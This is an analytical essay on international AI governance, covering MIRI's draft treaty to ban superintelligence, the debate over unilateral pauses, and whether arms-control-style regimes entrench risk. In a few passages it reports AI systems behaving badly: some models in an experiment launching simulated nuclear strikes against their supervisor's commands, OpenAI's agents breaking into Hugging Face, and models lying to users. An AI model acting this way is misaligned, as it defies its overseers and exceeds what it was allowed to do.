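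Scher and Thiergart concluded that most of the verification methods needed years of development, but that inspectors with enough physical access could often do without them. Under the draft treaty, if inspectors can't tell what a group of chips is doing, the owner has to switch it off. So a treaty signed before the technology was ready could still work, but companies and their customers would lose the use of many more chips.

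A newer problem is how people use existing models. Under the draft, inspectors would mainly monitor new training, because Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing models couldn't contribute much to building superintelligence. They warned that if AI became able to automate AI research, inspectors would also have to monitor its use, which would be more intrusive and perhaps impossible. Less than a year later, employees of AI companies warned in "Pacing the Frontier" that their companies might be close to automating AI research. A government that took up the draft today would probably have to add monitoring of use.

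### Action against outsiders

Countries that refused to join couldn't buy AI chips or the machines that make them. If one of them tried to build superintelligence anyway, members would begin with sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, or at once in an emergency, they could take what the draft calls Protective Actions, which might include sabotaging the project's computers, seizing its chips or bombing its data centres.

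Members could also attack one another in this way, and would promise not to retaliate. An attacking state would have to explain publicly what it was targeting and what would make it stop, and couldn't use the attack to take territory or overthrow a government. The treaty would therefore include the threat behind Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, along with an agreed limit and rules about when to strike.

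The written limit is an improvement, because governments would know in advance what might provoke an attack. But non-members wouldn't have promised to accept an attack, and some of them might have nuclear weapons. The Executive Council would review each attack only afterwards, and since it decides unanimously, the United States or China could probably block a ruling against itself. Scher and colleagues justify early attacks as self-defence under the UN Charter, but many international lawyers would dispute that justification when no armed attack is imminent.

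A member could leave with 12 months' notice, during which it would have to hand over or destroy its larger groups of chips and its equipment for making advanced ones. Other members could still attack it later if it resumed work on superintelligence. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that penalties didn't stop North Korea after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The withdrawal rule might work on a country that depended on imported chips. But if the United States or China left and kept its chips, the other members would have to let it or risk a major war, so the researchers mention stronger options, such as switches that would let the two countries disable each other's chips.

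### When the ban would end

The researchers suggest several conditions for lifting the restrictions. Alignment researchers would need a record of solving problems over many years and have to agree on methods that work for superintelligence. Governments would need strong protections against theft and misuse. An internationally monitored project would then proceed cautiously, so the ban might end in something like an international monopoly. Leaders could also insist on dealing with unemployment or the concentration of power first.

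The philosopher Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argues in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that developing AI safely depends on restraint, progress in safety research, and the ability to judge how dangerous the next step is. A treaty can impose restraint but can't guarantee the other two, and the draft doesn't specify a test for whether they have been achieved. Researchers might also learn more slowly without new systems to study, as Amodei argued about the 2023 calls for a pause.

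Some people fear that a ban would never end. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have* (2026), the pseudonymous writer wolajacy argues that AI now advances mainly because investors keep spending more, and that they might not come back if a pause broke that momentum. wolajacy thinks that never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

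Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, finds this fear bizarre, because people won't forget about AI if it is as valuable as its supporters believe. Grace compares those who hold the fear to someone on fire who refuses help because they might never get warm again.

This is a good reply to people who oppose a pause of a year or two. It is less reassuring about the MIRI draft, which would also ban better chips and let either the United States or China veto an end to the restrictions. A country that was behind in AI might be slow to agree to lift them. But either country could withdraw, so a ban that both had come to regret probably wouldn't last.

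### What the authors admit it would cost

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under the treaty the world would lose whatever benefits more capable general AI would have brought, including ones nobody can predict. People could keep today's systems and develop specialised ones, but a specialised system may be a poor substitute if the best way to find a new medicine turns out to be a better general AI scientist.

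The United States would also give up its lead, and China would gain an equal say over what Americans may build. Companies and investors would lose money. Inspectors might learn commercial or military secrets, so the draft would require training data to stay at the site and a record of who looked at it. Military data centres would get more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors, which the researchers concede other members might see as unfair.

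Readers may worry most that the treaty is authoritarian, because governments would put AI infrastructure under central supervision, monitor training runs and keep lists of scientists. The researchers reply that the present course is more dangerous, because between one and ten people might end up controlling the first superintelligence. They would limit each agency's authority and have several countries share control. Their comparison is reasonable if superintelligence is near. If it is decades away, the treaty would create the surveillance long before the concentration of power it is meant to prevent might happen.

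The researchers think that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction would justify the treaty. They believe the real chance is much higher because they think developers aren't on course to solve alignment in time. Someone who thought the chance was one in 10,000 could accept every other step of their argument and still reject the treaty.

### Could it start, and what if it failed?

The most obvious objection is that governments won't agree. Scher and colleagues accept this is true today, but expect it to change once leaders understand the danger. Hiroshima is a discouraging precedent, since it only partly persuaded Truman. They also describe a gradual approach, which would start with sharing information and other ways to build confidence, then add restrictions as political support grew. This approach seems more realistic, and its first steps would look much like those of the pacing plans.

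Breakout is harder to deal with because the chips would still exist. A country that cheated openly could use its data centres for a large training run, perhaps before anyone could stop it. The researchers considered destroying all AI chips and the factories that make them, after which a cheater might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against it because people would lose the AI services those chips run. The draft would instead let the Executive Council limit how many chips the world makes each year, so that the stock available to a cheater didn't grow too quickly.

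If the ban collapsed, a sudden race might follow, because of the overhang that Larsen and colleagues expect from nearly any slowdown. A comment under *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* points out that powerful AI might then arrive later but leave society less time to deal with the final and most dangerous stage.

MIRI's draft treaty handles the risk of rapid progress after a halt ends better than most plans do, because it bans research. If nobody has been improving algorithms or chips, much less progress will have built up by then. But this protection depends on how well the research ban works, and inspectors would find that ban the hardest part of the treaty to enforce.

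### Stopping alone

Many people who want a global halt also want companies to stop now, without waiting for one. Scott Alexander argued against this position in his October 2026 essay *Against SURA*, short for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander uses the term for three demands: that companies that take alignment seriously stop, that their employees quit, and that countries ban or heavily restrict AI, all regardless of whether their rivals continue.

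*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes a later reply in which Alexander's first choice is a pause that includes governments, and the second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies. Alexander thinks a global pause probably won't happen, and wants a fallback. The safety-minded companies would get as far ahead as they could, because if they stopped now they would have no lead to use. They would stop together just before AI became truly dangerous, use their lead to make one system safe, and release it just before less careful companies caught up.

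In *Three Points About AI Safety*, the economics blogger Decker (2026) agrees that trailing companies would catch up and take more risks. Decker also thinks AI will have no realistic way to kill everyone for at least three years. Mechanize, an AI company, sponsored the post, though Decker says the views are independent.

Scher and colleagues partly share Alexander's concern. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, which is one reason they want a treaty that covers every country.

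The fallback depends heavily on the size of the lead. Alexander's *Pause For Thought*, on Astral Codex Ten, discusses a similar idea using the example of a West that is two years ahead of China and could pause for almost all of that time. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, expects Anthropic's lead to be less than a month. That would leave less than a month to solve a problem that MIRI expects to take decades. If CA23 is right, the safety-minded companies are taking part in the race, and perhaps speeding it up, for a few extra weeks at the end.

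In *Contra Scott on SURA* (Vitalik, 2026), Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects on moral grounds that almost anyone can believe they are the good side and should therefore build the dangerous thing first. Vitalik thinks people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same, and the fallback fails this test because if every company and country followed it, they would all race. Alexander can answer that some competitors are more careful than others, but the careless ones would also claim to be careful, and outsiders would have trouble telling them apart.

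Mowshowitz agrees with Alexander that a global pause may well fail and that somebody should prepare for that. But he doubts that people have to choose. Some employees can quit and warn the public while others stay. He also thinks moderate forms of stopping would probably help even if the race continued.

In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, the safety researcher Irving (2026) describes one form a unilateral pause could take. A leading lab would announce that it had stopped training frontier models, defining the pause so as to disrupt its other work least. Its researchers would keep their jobs and move to alignment and to improving existing products. If other labs didn't follow, it would resume training.

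Irving's version avoids Alexander's main objection because it includes a plan in case the race continues. A three-month pause would set a lab back about three months, and the lab would spend some of that time on safety research. Alexander would prefer each lab to promise to stop if the others do. Irving replies that this isn't simpler, since a lab would have to decide from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals were ready, and companies rarely act on such evidence.

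The unsigned nuclear testing moratorium worked in much the same way, but each side could detect most of the other's explosions, and a training run gives off no comparable signal. Embedded evaluators like those Anthropic has begun to let in could confirm that an American lab had stopped, but they couldn't tell that lab what its Chinese competitors were doing.

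## Would a stability regime make the danger permanent?

Nuclear arms control lasted for more than 50 years without removing nuclear weapons, and its critics say it helped preserve them. A regime that managed competition in AI could have the same effect. Whether it would be worse than a ban depends mainly on whether the yearly risk fell while rivals kept building, and on what would happen if a ban collapsed.

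"Permanent" means something slightly different for AI than for nuclear weapons. A warhead can sit in a silo for decades, so nuclear danger can stay at roughly the same level. Most stability plans for AI let capabilities rise until somebody builds superintelligence, after which the danger has either passed or caused its harm. These plans could entrench AI development so that nobody could stop it before that point. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is closer to the nuclear case, because the threat of sabotage might hold rivals just short of automated research for decades.

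### Four routes to entrenchment

Organisations that depend on a regime will usually defend it. American presidents won support for nuclear treaties by funding laboratories and new weapons, but AI companies don't need a treaty to become powerful. In his Forethought critique of Plan A, Tom Davidson notes that Nvidia successfully lobbied the US government to remove export controls on its chips, and he expects far stronger resistance to destroying data centres.

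Under Plan A, ordinary voters might also resist shutting down the data centres. By the late 2030s most of them would live on a dividend that presumably came from the AI economy, so a shutdown would cut nearly everyone's income.

Pacing would add only some evaluators and auditors to an existing industry. But experts might be slow to call for anything stronger. McNamara observes that AI's expert communities are closer to commercial interests than the nuclear scientists who worked for governments were, and that money might distort debates about safety. An international monopoly would remove the companies, but then the people best qualified to say that nobody could build superintelligence safely would all work for the body that was supposed to build it.

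A regime can also make the holders of a dangerous technology seem legitimate, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty did for five nuclear powers. A company that let evaluators in and observed a waiting period could present itself as a responsible builder of superintelligence. Campaigners who said no company could build it responsibly might then look unreasonable. MAIM could similarly legitimize states, since the United States and China would accept each other's AI industries while keeping dangerous systems away from weaker groups. Plan A would let companies in more countries catch up, which is fairer but gives more governments a reason to keep developing AI.

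Rules can also take legitimacy away. McNamara argues that the norms behind the nuclear taboo could be a model for stigmatising unsafe AI practices. A legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement might lead people to believe that no respectable company lets its models build their successors unsupervised. That belief could make a later ban easier.

Success may also make people less worried. Amodei called for pacing after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. If evaluators and waiting periods prevented another such incident, politicians might decide they had solved the problem, even though Anthropic's trial would delay automated research by only about two weeks. Plan A is especially vulnerable to fading concern because, as Davidson points out, its threat of destruction works only while both governments remain convinced that a sudden jump to superintelligence would be too dangerous. A new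 president might not share that view, and public support for a slowdown could fade.

Regular reports from evaluators could help keep people worried if the public saw them. The public often learned about nuclear near misses only years later.

The last route is dependence on mutual threats, which matters most for MAIM and Plan A. The review *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* asks whether Plan A would mean "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". China might treat even the closure of US data centres in Mongolia as a warning sign, because the United States would then have less to lose by breaking the deal. MAIM similarly discourages labs from protecting themselves too well.

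Pacing doesn't need such threats, and an international monopoly would need them mainly against outsiders. Pacing therefore seems the least likely of these plans to entrench the danger, but in its present form it also reduces the danger the least. Plan A could entrench the danger by all four routes, but it would give researchers much more time to work on alignment.

### How the risks add up

A simple calculation shows what would make one regime safer than another. Let *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on be the chance of catastrophe in each year of a stability regime, provided none has happened already. Over *T* years, the total chance is

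1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*_T).

For a ban, let *q* be the yearly chance that it collapses and *c* the chance that a collapse leads to catastrophe. If the ban is safe while it lasts, and the race after a collapse settles the matter one way or the other, the total chance is

*c*[1 − (1 − *q*)^*T*].

The next table applies these formulas to six cases. All the inputs are illustrative, because nobody knows the real ones.

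| Regime | Total risk over 10 years | Over 50 years | Over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability, with a constant risk of 1% a year | 10% | 39% | 63% |
| Stability, with a risk that starts at 2% and falls by a tenth each year | 12% | 18% | 18% |
| Stability, with the same falling risk until it gets stuck at 0.5% a year | 12% | 29% | 44% |
| Ban, with a 3% yearly chance of collapse and a 50% chance of catastrophe afterwards | 13% | 39% | 48% |
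| The same ban, with a 90% chance of catastrophe after collapse | 24% | 70% | 86% |
| The same ban, but the chance of catastrophe after collapse starts at 50% and falls by a twentieth each year | 11% | 19% | 19% |

After 50 years, a stability regime with a constant risk of 1 per cent has about the same total risk as the basic ban. The stability regime is slightly safer until then. The ban is safer afterwards because it collapses only once, so its total risk can never exceed 50 per cent, while the regime's total keeps rising towards certainty.

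If the risk instead falls by a tenth each year, from 2 per cent to 1.8 per cent, then 1.62 per cent and so on, the yearly risks add up to only 20 per cent, even over an endless series. The total chance of a catastrophe is slightly lower, at about 18 per cent, because it can happen only once. Almost all of that risk comes in the first few decades, so extending the regime beyond that adds little risk.

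Entrenchment is clearest in a regime whose annual risk falls to 0.5 per cent and stays there. At first it does as well as a regime whose risk keeps falling, but after a century its cumulative risk is 44 per cent instead of 18. Critics of nuclear arms control make roughly this complaint. They can accept that the treaties reduced the danger at first and still object that the reductions stopped.

The annual risk under an AI regime might rise, since most stability plans allow more capable systems. If it started at 1 per cent and grew by a tenth each year, the cumulative risk would reach about 44 per cent in 20 years.

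Whether the risk would fall depends largely on alignment research. Amodei thinks researchers learn most from capable models, and AI companies hope to automate much of the work. But Scher and colleagues argue that the first systems capable of doing alignment research may not be able to solve the hardest problems quickly, while more capable ones would be more dangerous to build. The systems would also have to be aligned already or do useful work under supervision despite being misaligned. Scher and colleagues think neither is likely, and note that developers haven't solved much easier problems, such as stopping models from lying to users.

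If they are right, a stability regime would look more like the constant or rising cases. But slower learning could also hurt a ban. In the ban's last row, the chance of catastrophe after a collapse falls because researchers use the time well. They might make less progress than that without capable models to study.

How much worse a collapse would make things also depends on how dangerous a race would be today. Suppose a race now has a 10 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, but a race after a collapse would have a 50 per cent chance because unused chips and methods had piled up. The ban's 39 per cent risk over 50 years would then be much worse than racing immediately. But if a race now had a 90 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, a collapse could hardly make things worse. Davidson makes this point about a breakdown of Plan A. It explains a good deal of the disagreement about pauses,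 because pessimists about a race today have much less to lose from a failed pause.

As long as *c* doesn't rise during a ban, the total risk stays below *c*, the risk of racing immediately. A deal against all AI progress only needs to last until researchers can build superintelligence safely, or at least long enough to make the eventual race less dangerous. A commenter under *What's the plan for Plan A legislation* says the main case for Plan A over a shutdown is that such a deal can't last for millennia, but it doesn't need to.

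The 3 per cent figure for a ban's collapse is a guess, but the record of nuclear arms control suggests it isn't absurd. The SALT I interim agreement, the ABM and INF treaties, START and New START have all ended. They were in force for a combined 96 years, so the rate of ending was about 5 per cent a year.

The bans on biological and chemical weapons have done better. They have been in force for 51 and 29 years, though the Soviet Union violated the biological ban for much of that time. An AI ban might be more fragile than either, because governments would want the AI it forbids much more than they want biological or chemical weapons.

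The table is biased towards stability in one respect, because it includes the risk that bans collapse but assumes that stability regimes last. The AI Futures Project itself estimated a 48 per cent chance that Plan A would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years. If half of those failures led to catastrophe, the risk from failure alone would be 24 per cent in the first decade, nearly twice the figure for the basic ban. But the project also thinks a shutdown could plausibly collapse within about a decade, so a fair comparison might give both the same chance of failing.

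The table also understates the ban's risk because it ignores secret projects. In *Executive summary*, hardlyworking1 writes that the risk of a secret project building superintelligence grows with the length of the pause. Scher and colleagues accept that leaders may one day have to weigh this risk against the risk of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. If secret projects added a 0.5 per cent chance of catastrophe each year, the basic ban's total risk would rise to about 48 per cent over 50 years and 56 per cent over 100.

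### Where the nuclear comparison fails

The theory of strategic stability assumed that missiles would stay in their silos until somebody ordered a launch, and both superpowers could rely on that. AI systems, however, may do things their owners never ordered. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) cites an experiment on 12 AI models, in which some launched simulated nuclear strikes against their supervisor's commands. These were older models in an artificial setting, so the result is better evidence that this can happen than of how often it would. This difference between missiles and AI favours a ban, because two governments can keep a perfect balance and still lose control of their systems.

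Nuclear weapons also don't improve themselves, so a limit of 1,550 deployed warheads meant much the same in 2026 as it had in 2011. AI changes so quickly that a limit may be out of date before negotiators agree on it, a problem that Fujimoto and Benz take from an article by Henry Kissinger and the political scientist Graham Allison. Recursive self-improvement would make this a more serious problem for any agreement, but probably most of all for a balance, since a small lead could grow while both sides obeyed the rules. A ban that covered research would at least be an attempt to stop the change. If that part of the ban failed, however, better methods would soon make its compute limits too loose.

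AI also has far more civilian uses than nuclear weapons. McNamara expects it to improve healthcare and reduce carbon emissions, and thinks poor countries could adapt much of it fairly cheaply. These benefits are probably the strongest argument against a ban, because a ban on AI, unlike one on warheads, could mean giving up cures for diseases. But they also strengthen the entrenchment charge. As more hospitals and businesses came to rely on each new generation of AI, governments would find it harder to stop building the next one. If a ban will ever be necessary, delaying it would therefore make it more disruptive.

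Critics of AI arms control often say that inspectors can't count AI the way they count missiles. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that the same model can switch from writing a legal brief to helping with a cyberattack, and an inspector would see no change in the inventory. They expect China to cheat on any agreement, and they want the United States to move as fast as possible while denying China and its allies access to advanced chips, tools and expertise.

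Fujimoto and Benz, who support arms control, describe a similar difficulty. The INF Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the outwardly identical SS-25. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads, but no instrument can establish whether an AI model will cause harm. Researchers who study the inner workings of these models don't yet have methods that all experts would accept.

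This difference is a bigger problem for a ban than for a balance, because small counting errors matter less when everyone is allowed a large stock. But the models are the hardest part to inspect. Chips are easier, and *AI 2040* expects governments to find 98.5 per cent of them. Dodge and Hochberg's alternative also depends on controlling chips, because the United States can't keep them from China without knowing where they go. Their objection is therefore stronger against limits on capability or use than against limits on large data centres. Their doubts about China's intentions are harder to answer, but they also apply to MAIM and pacing.

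There are also more people to control than with nuclear weapons. Yang (2026), in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, points out that a handful of states hold nuclear weapons, in known places and under chains of command, while most AI risk has no such boundaries. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to many models, Chinese models grew from a small minority of traffic in February 2026 to a majority in September. A deal between two governments can't cover every use of such models. This is a problem for both bans and balances, but less so for the danger of superintelligence, which for now requires far more chips than an ordinary user has.

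Research might make AI safe, which is the most hopeful difference between AI and nuclear weapons. No research could make a bomb safe, because its purpose is to destroy things, so arms controllers could remove the danger only by removing the weapons. Since AI developers may have another way, a regime that looks like permanent management could be temporary. This is the best reply to the charge that stability management must repeat the nuclear experience. It supports whichever regime gives researchers enough time and suitable systems to study, which could also be a ban that ends once they succeed.

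But alignment would remove only one of the two dangers. A perfectly obedient superintelligence would make it easier for its owner to dominate everyone else. Scher and colleagues think governments would need years to deal with concentrated power, misuse and unemployment even if somebody solved alignment quickly. The nuclear comparison is still useful for these problems, and a stability regime could end with a few states or companies holding power that no one could take from them.

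### What a ban could entrench

A ban would create its own organisations and habits. Under MIRI's draft treaty, monitoring of AI researchers might begin with staff at the leading companies, but it could easily grow. Scher and colleagues say governments could extend it to engineers who design and make chips, and they estimate that the main hardware companies employ about a million people. They also think the research restrictions might have to cover entirely new approaches to AI.

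Governments rarely give up such powers quickly. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) cites the American "born secret" doctrine of 1946 as a precedent for restricting research. It makes information about nuclear weapons secret as soon as anyone creates it, even someone who has never worked for the government, and it is still American law 80 years later. In a footnote, Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might explore treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity. That may be proportionate if superintelligence would kill everyone, but officials would need to be very careful about whom they accused.

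A ban could also make the ranking of states permanent. The draft's governing council would consist "initially and perhaps ultimately" of the United States and China. Other members could suggest amendments and attend reviews every three years, but the council could ignore them. This resembles the privileged position of the five nuclear powers, except that neither the United States nor China could keep the forbidden technology.

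Companies that already owned the best models would also gain, because the ban would protect them from new competitors while it lasted. They might lose far more from the end of frontier development, but after a decade under the ban their successors could well prefer to keep it.

The forgone benefits would be harder to see. If a more capable AI system would have found a treatment for a disease, the patients would never know that the ban had delayed it, so they couldn't campaign against the ban. Developers and investors would probably campaign on their behalf, with mixed motives. How much these lost benefits should count depends on what specialised AI could achieve under the ban.

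Dodge and Hochberg raise another drawback of complying with any agreement. They argue that treaties limited what the United States could learn about the weapons they covered, while cheats continued to learn. The Soviet biological weapons programme is one example. Under an AI ban, honest countries might lose researchers who could recognise a dangerous new method, so inspectors would become less able to detect cheating the longer the ban worked. The draft's technical body could slow this loss by testing the models its members may still train.

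Entrenchment isn't always bad. The inspectorate that enforces the chemical weapons ban is meant to be permanent, because hardly anyone wants nerve gas to be allowed again. Someone who thinks the world should never build superintelligence would want an AI ban to be just as hard to remove. But MIRI's researchers want their proposed ban to end when the danger does, so they need to explain how an organisation built to prevent superintelligence could later decide to allow it.

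### Rules against entrenchment

An expiry date is the simplest safeguard, but its record in nuclear treaties is discouraging. The ABM and INF treaties had no expiry date and lasted 30 and 31 years. SALT I, START and New START had one and lasted 5, 15 and 15 years. Negotiators may have chosen expiry dates when they were less sure of an agreement, so the dates don't explain the whole difference. But New START ended partly because governments had to act to keep it and didn't. Deep Cuts' *Future formats of nuclear arms control* notes that Russia offered to observe the treaty's limits for another year, but not its monitoring measures. President Trump told a reporter that the offer sounded like a good idea, but the treaty lapsed.

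Expiry dates can still be useful to weaker parties. Countries without nuclear weapons lost much of their influence over the nuclear powers when they extended the Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely. A regime could preserve that influence without risking its limits if the permission to build expired, rather than the limits themselves. Governments would have to agree every year or two to let developers continue training more capable systems, and without agreement that training would stop. Altman and Brockman's proposed limits would work a little like this, since a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before going beyond each one. Renewals might become a formality, though, particularly if companies had already bought the chips for the next system.

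Binding steps towards tighter limits would address the weakness of Article VI, which promised negotiations without a deadline. The deadlines in the Chemical Weapons Convention worked fairly well, even though the United States and Russia missed the last one. An AI law could begin with a 14-day waiting period for new models and double it every year until developers met an agreed safety standard, so the wait would reach 224 days after four years. Companies would then have a strong reason to meet the standard, or to lobby for a weaker one.

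Scher and colleagues see the unanimity rule in MIRI's draft as protection against pressure to weaken the agreement, but the rule also lets either leading country block changes that would strengthen it. A better rule might let either country tighten the limits, at least for a time, but require both to agree before loosening them. The country that is behind could abuse this to hold back the leader, so the rule would probably need to apply equally to both and allow an independent review.

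Stated conditions for resuming development would help keep a ban from becoming permanent by accident. Whoever judges whether researchers have met them shouldn't work for a company that wants to resume, or for an inspectorate that would lose its purpose if the ban ended. The evidence should also be public where possible. In MIRI's draft, the technical body can test new models to see whether the limits need changing, but the detailed results stay secret unless the body's head decides that releasing them may reduce the risk of extinction. Some secrecy is sensible, since the results could help people build dangerous systems. But the public would then find it hard to know whether the ban was still necessary or could safely end.

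A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement prefers plans that people can correct later, and objects to publishing all AI research because publication can't be undone. Friedman also recommends reversible concessions, along with withdrawal periods, outside help with disputes, and laws that could survive a change of leaders. But a concession that is easy to reverse reassures a rival less. It makes more sense to keep the build-up reversible than to keep the restraint reversible, and Davidson's proposal to freeze compute first follows that logic.

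MIRI's proposed path to a ban shows how a stability regime might lead to prohibition or stop short of it. The United States and China would first promise not to use AI for purposes such as attacking critical infrastructure, and begin tracking chips at home. Next they would set up secure channels between officials and notify each other of major training runs. They would then negotiate limits and test ways of verifying them before signing the ban. A supporter of stability management could agree to almost everything before the signing. But the summary gives no dates for these stages, so the two governments could stop at exchanging notices of training runs and still say they were working toward a ban, much as the nuclear powers have done with disarmament since 1970.
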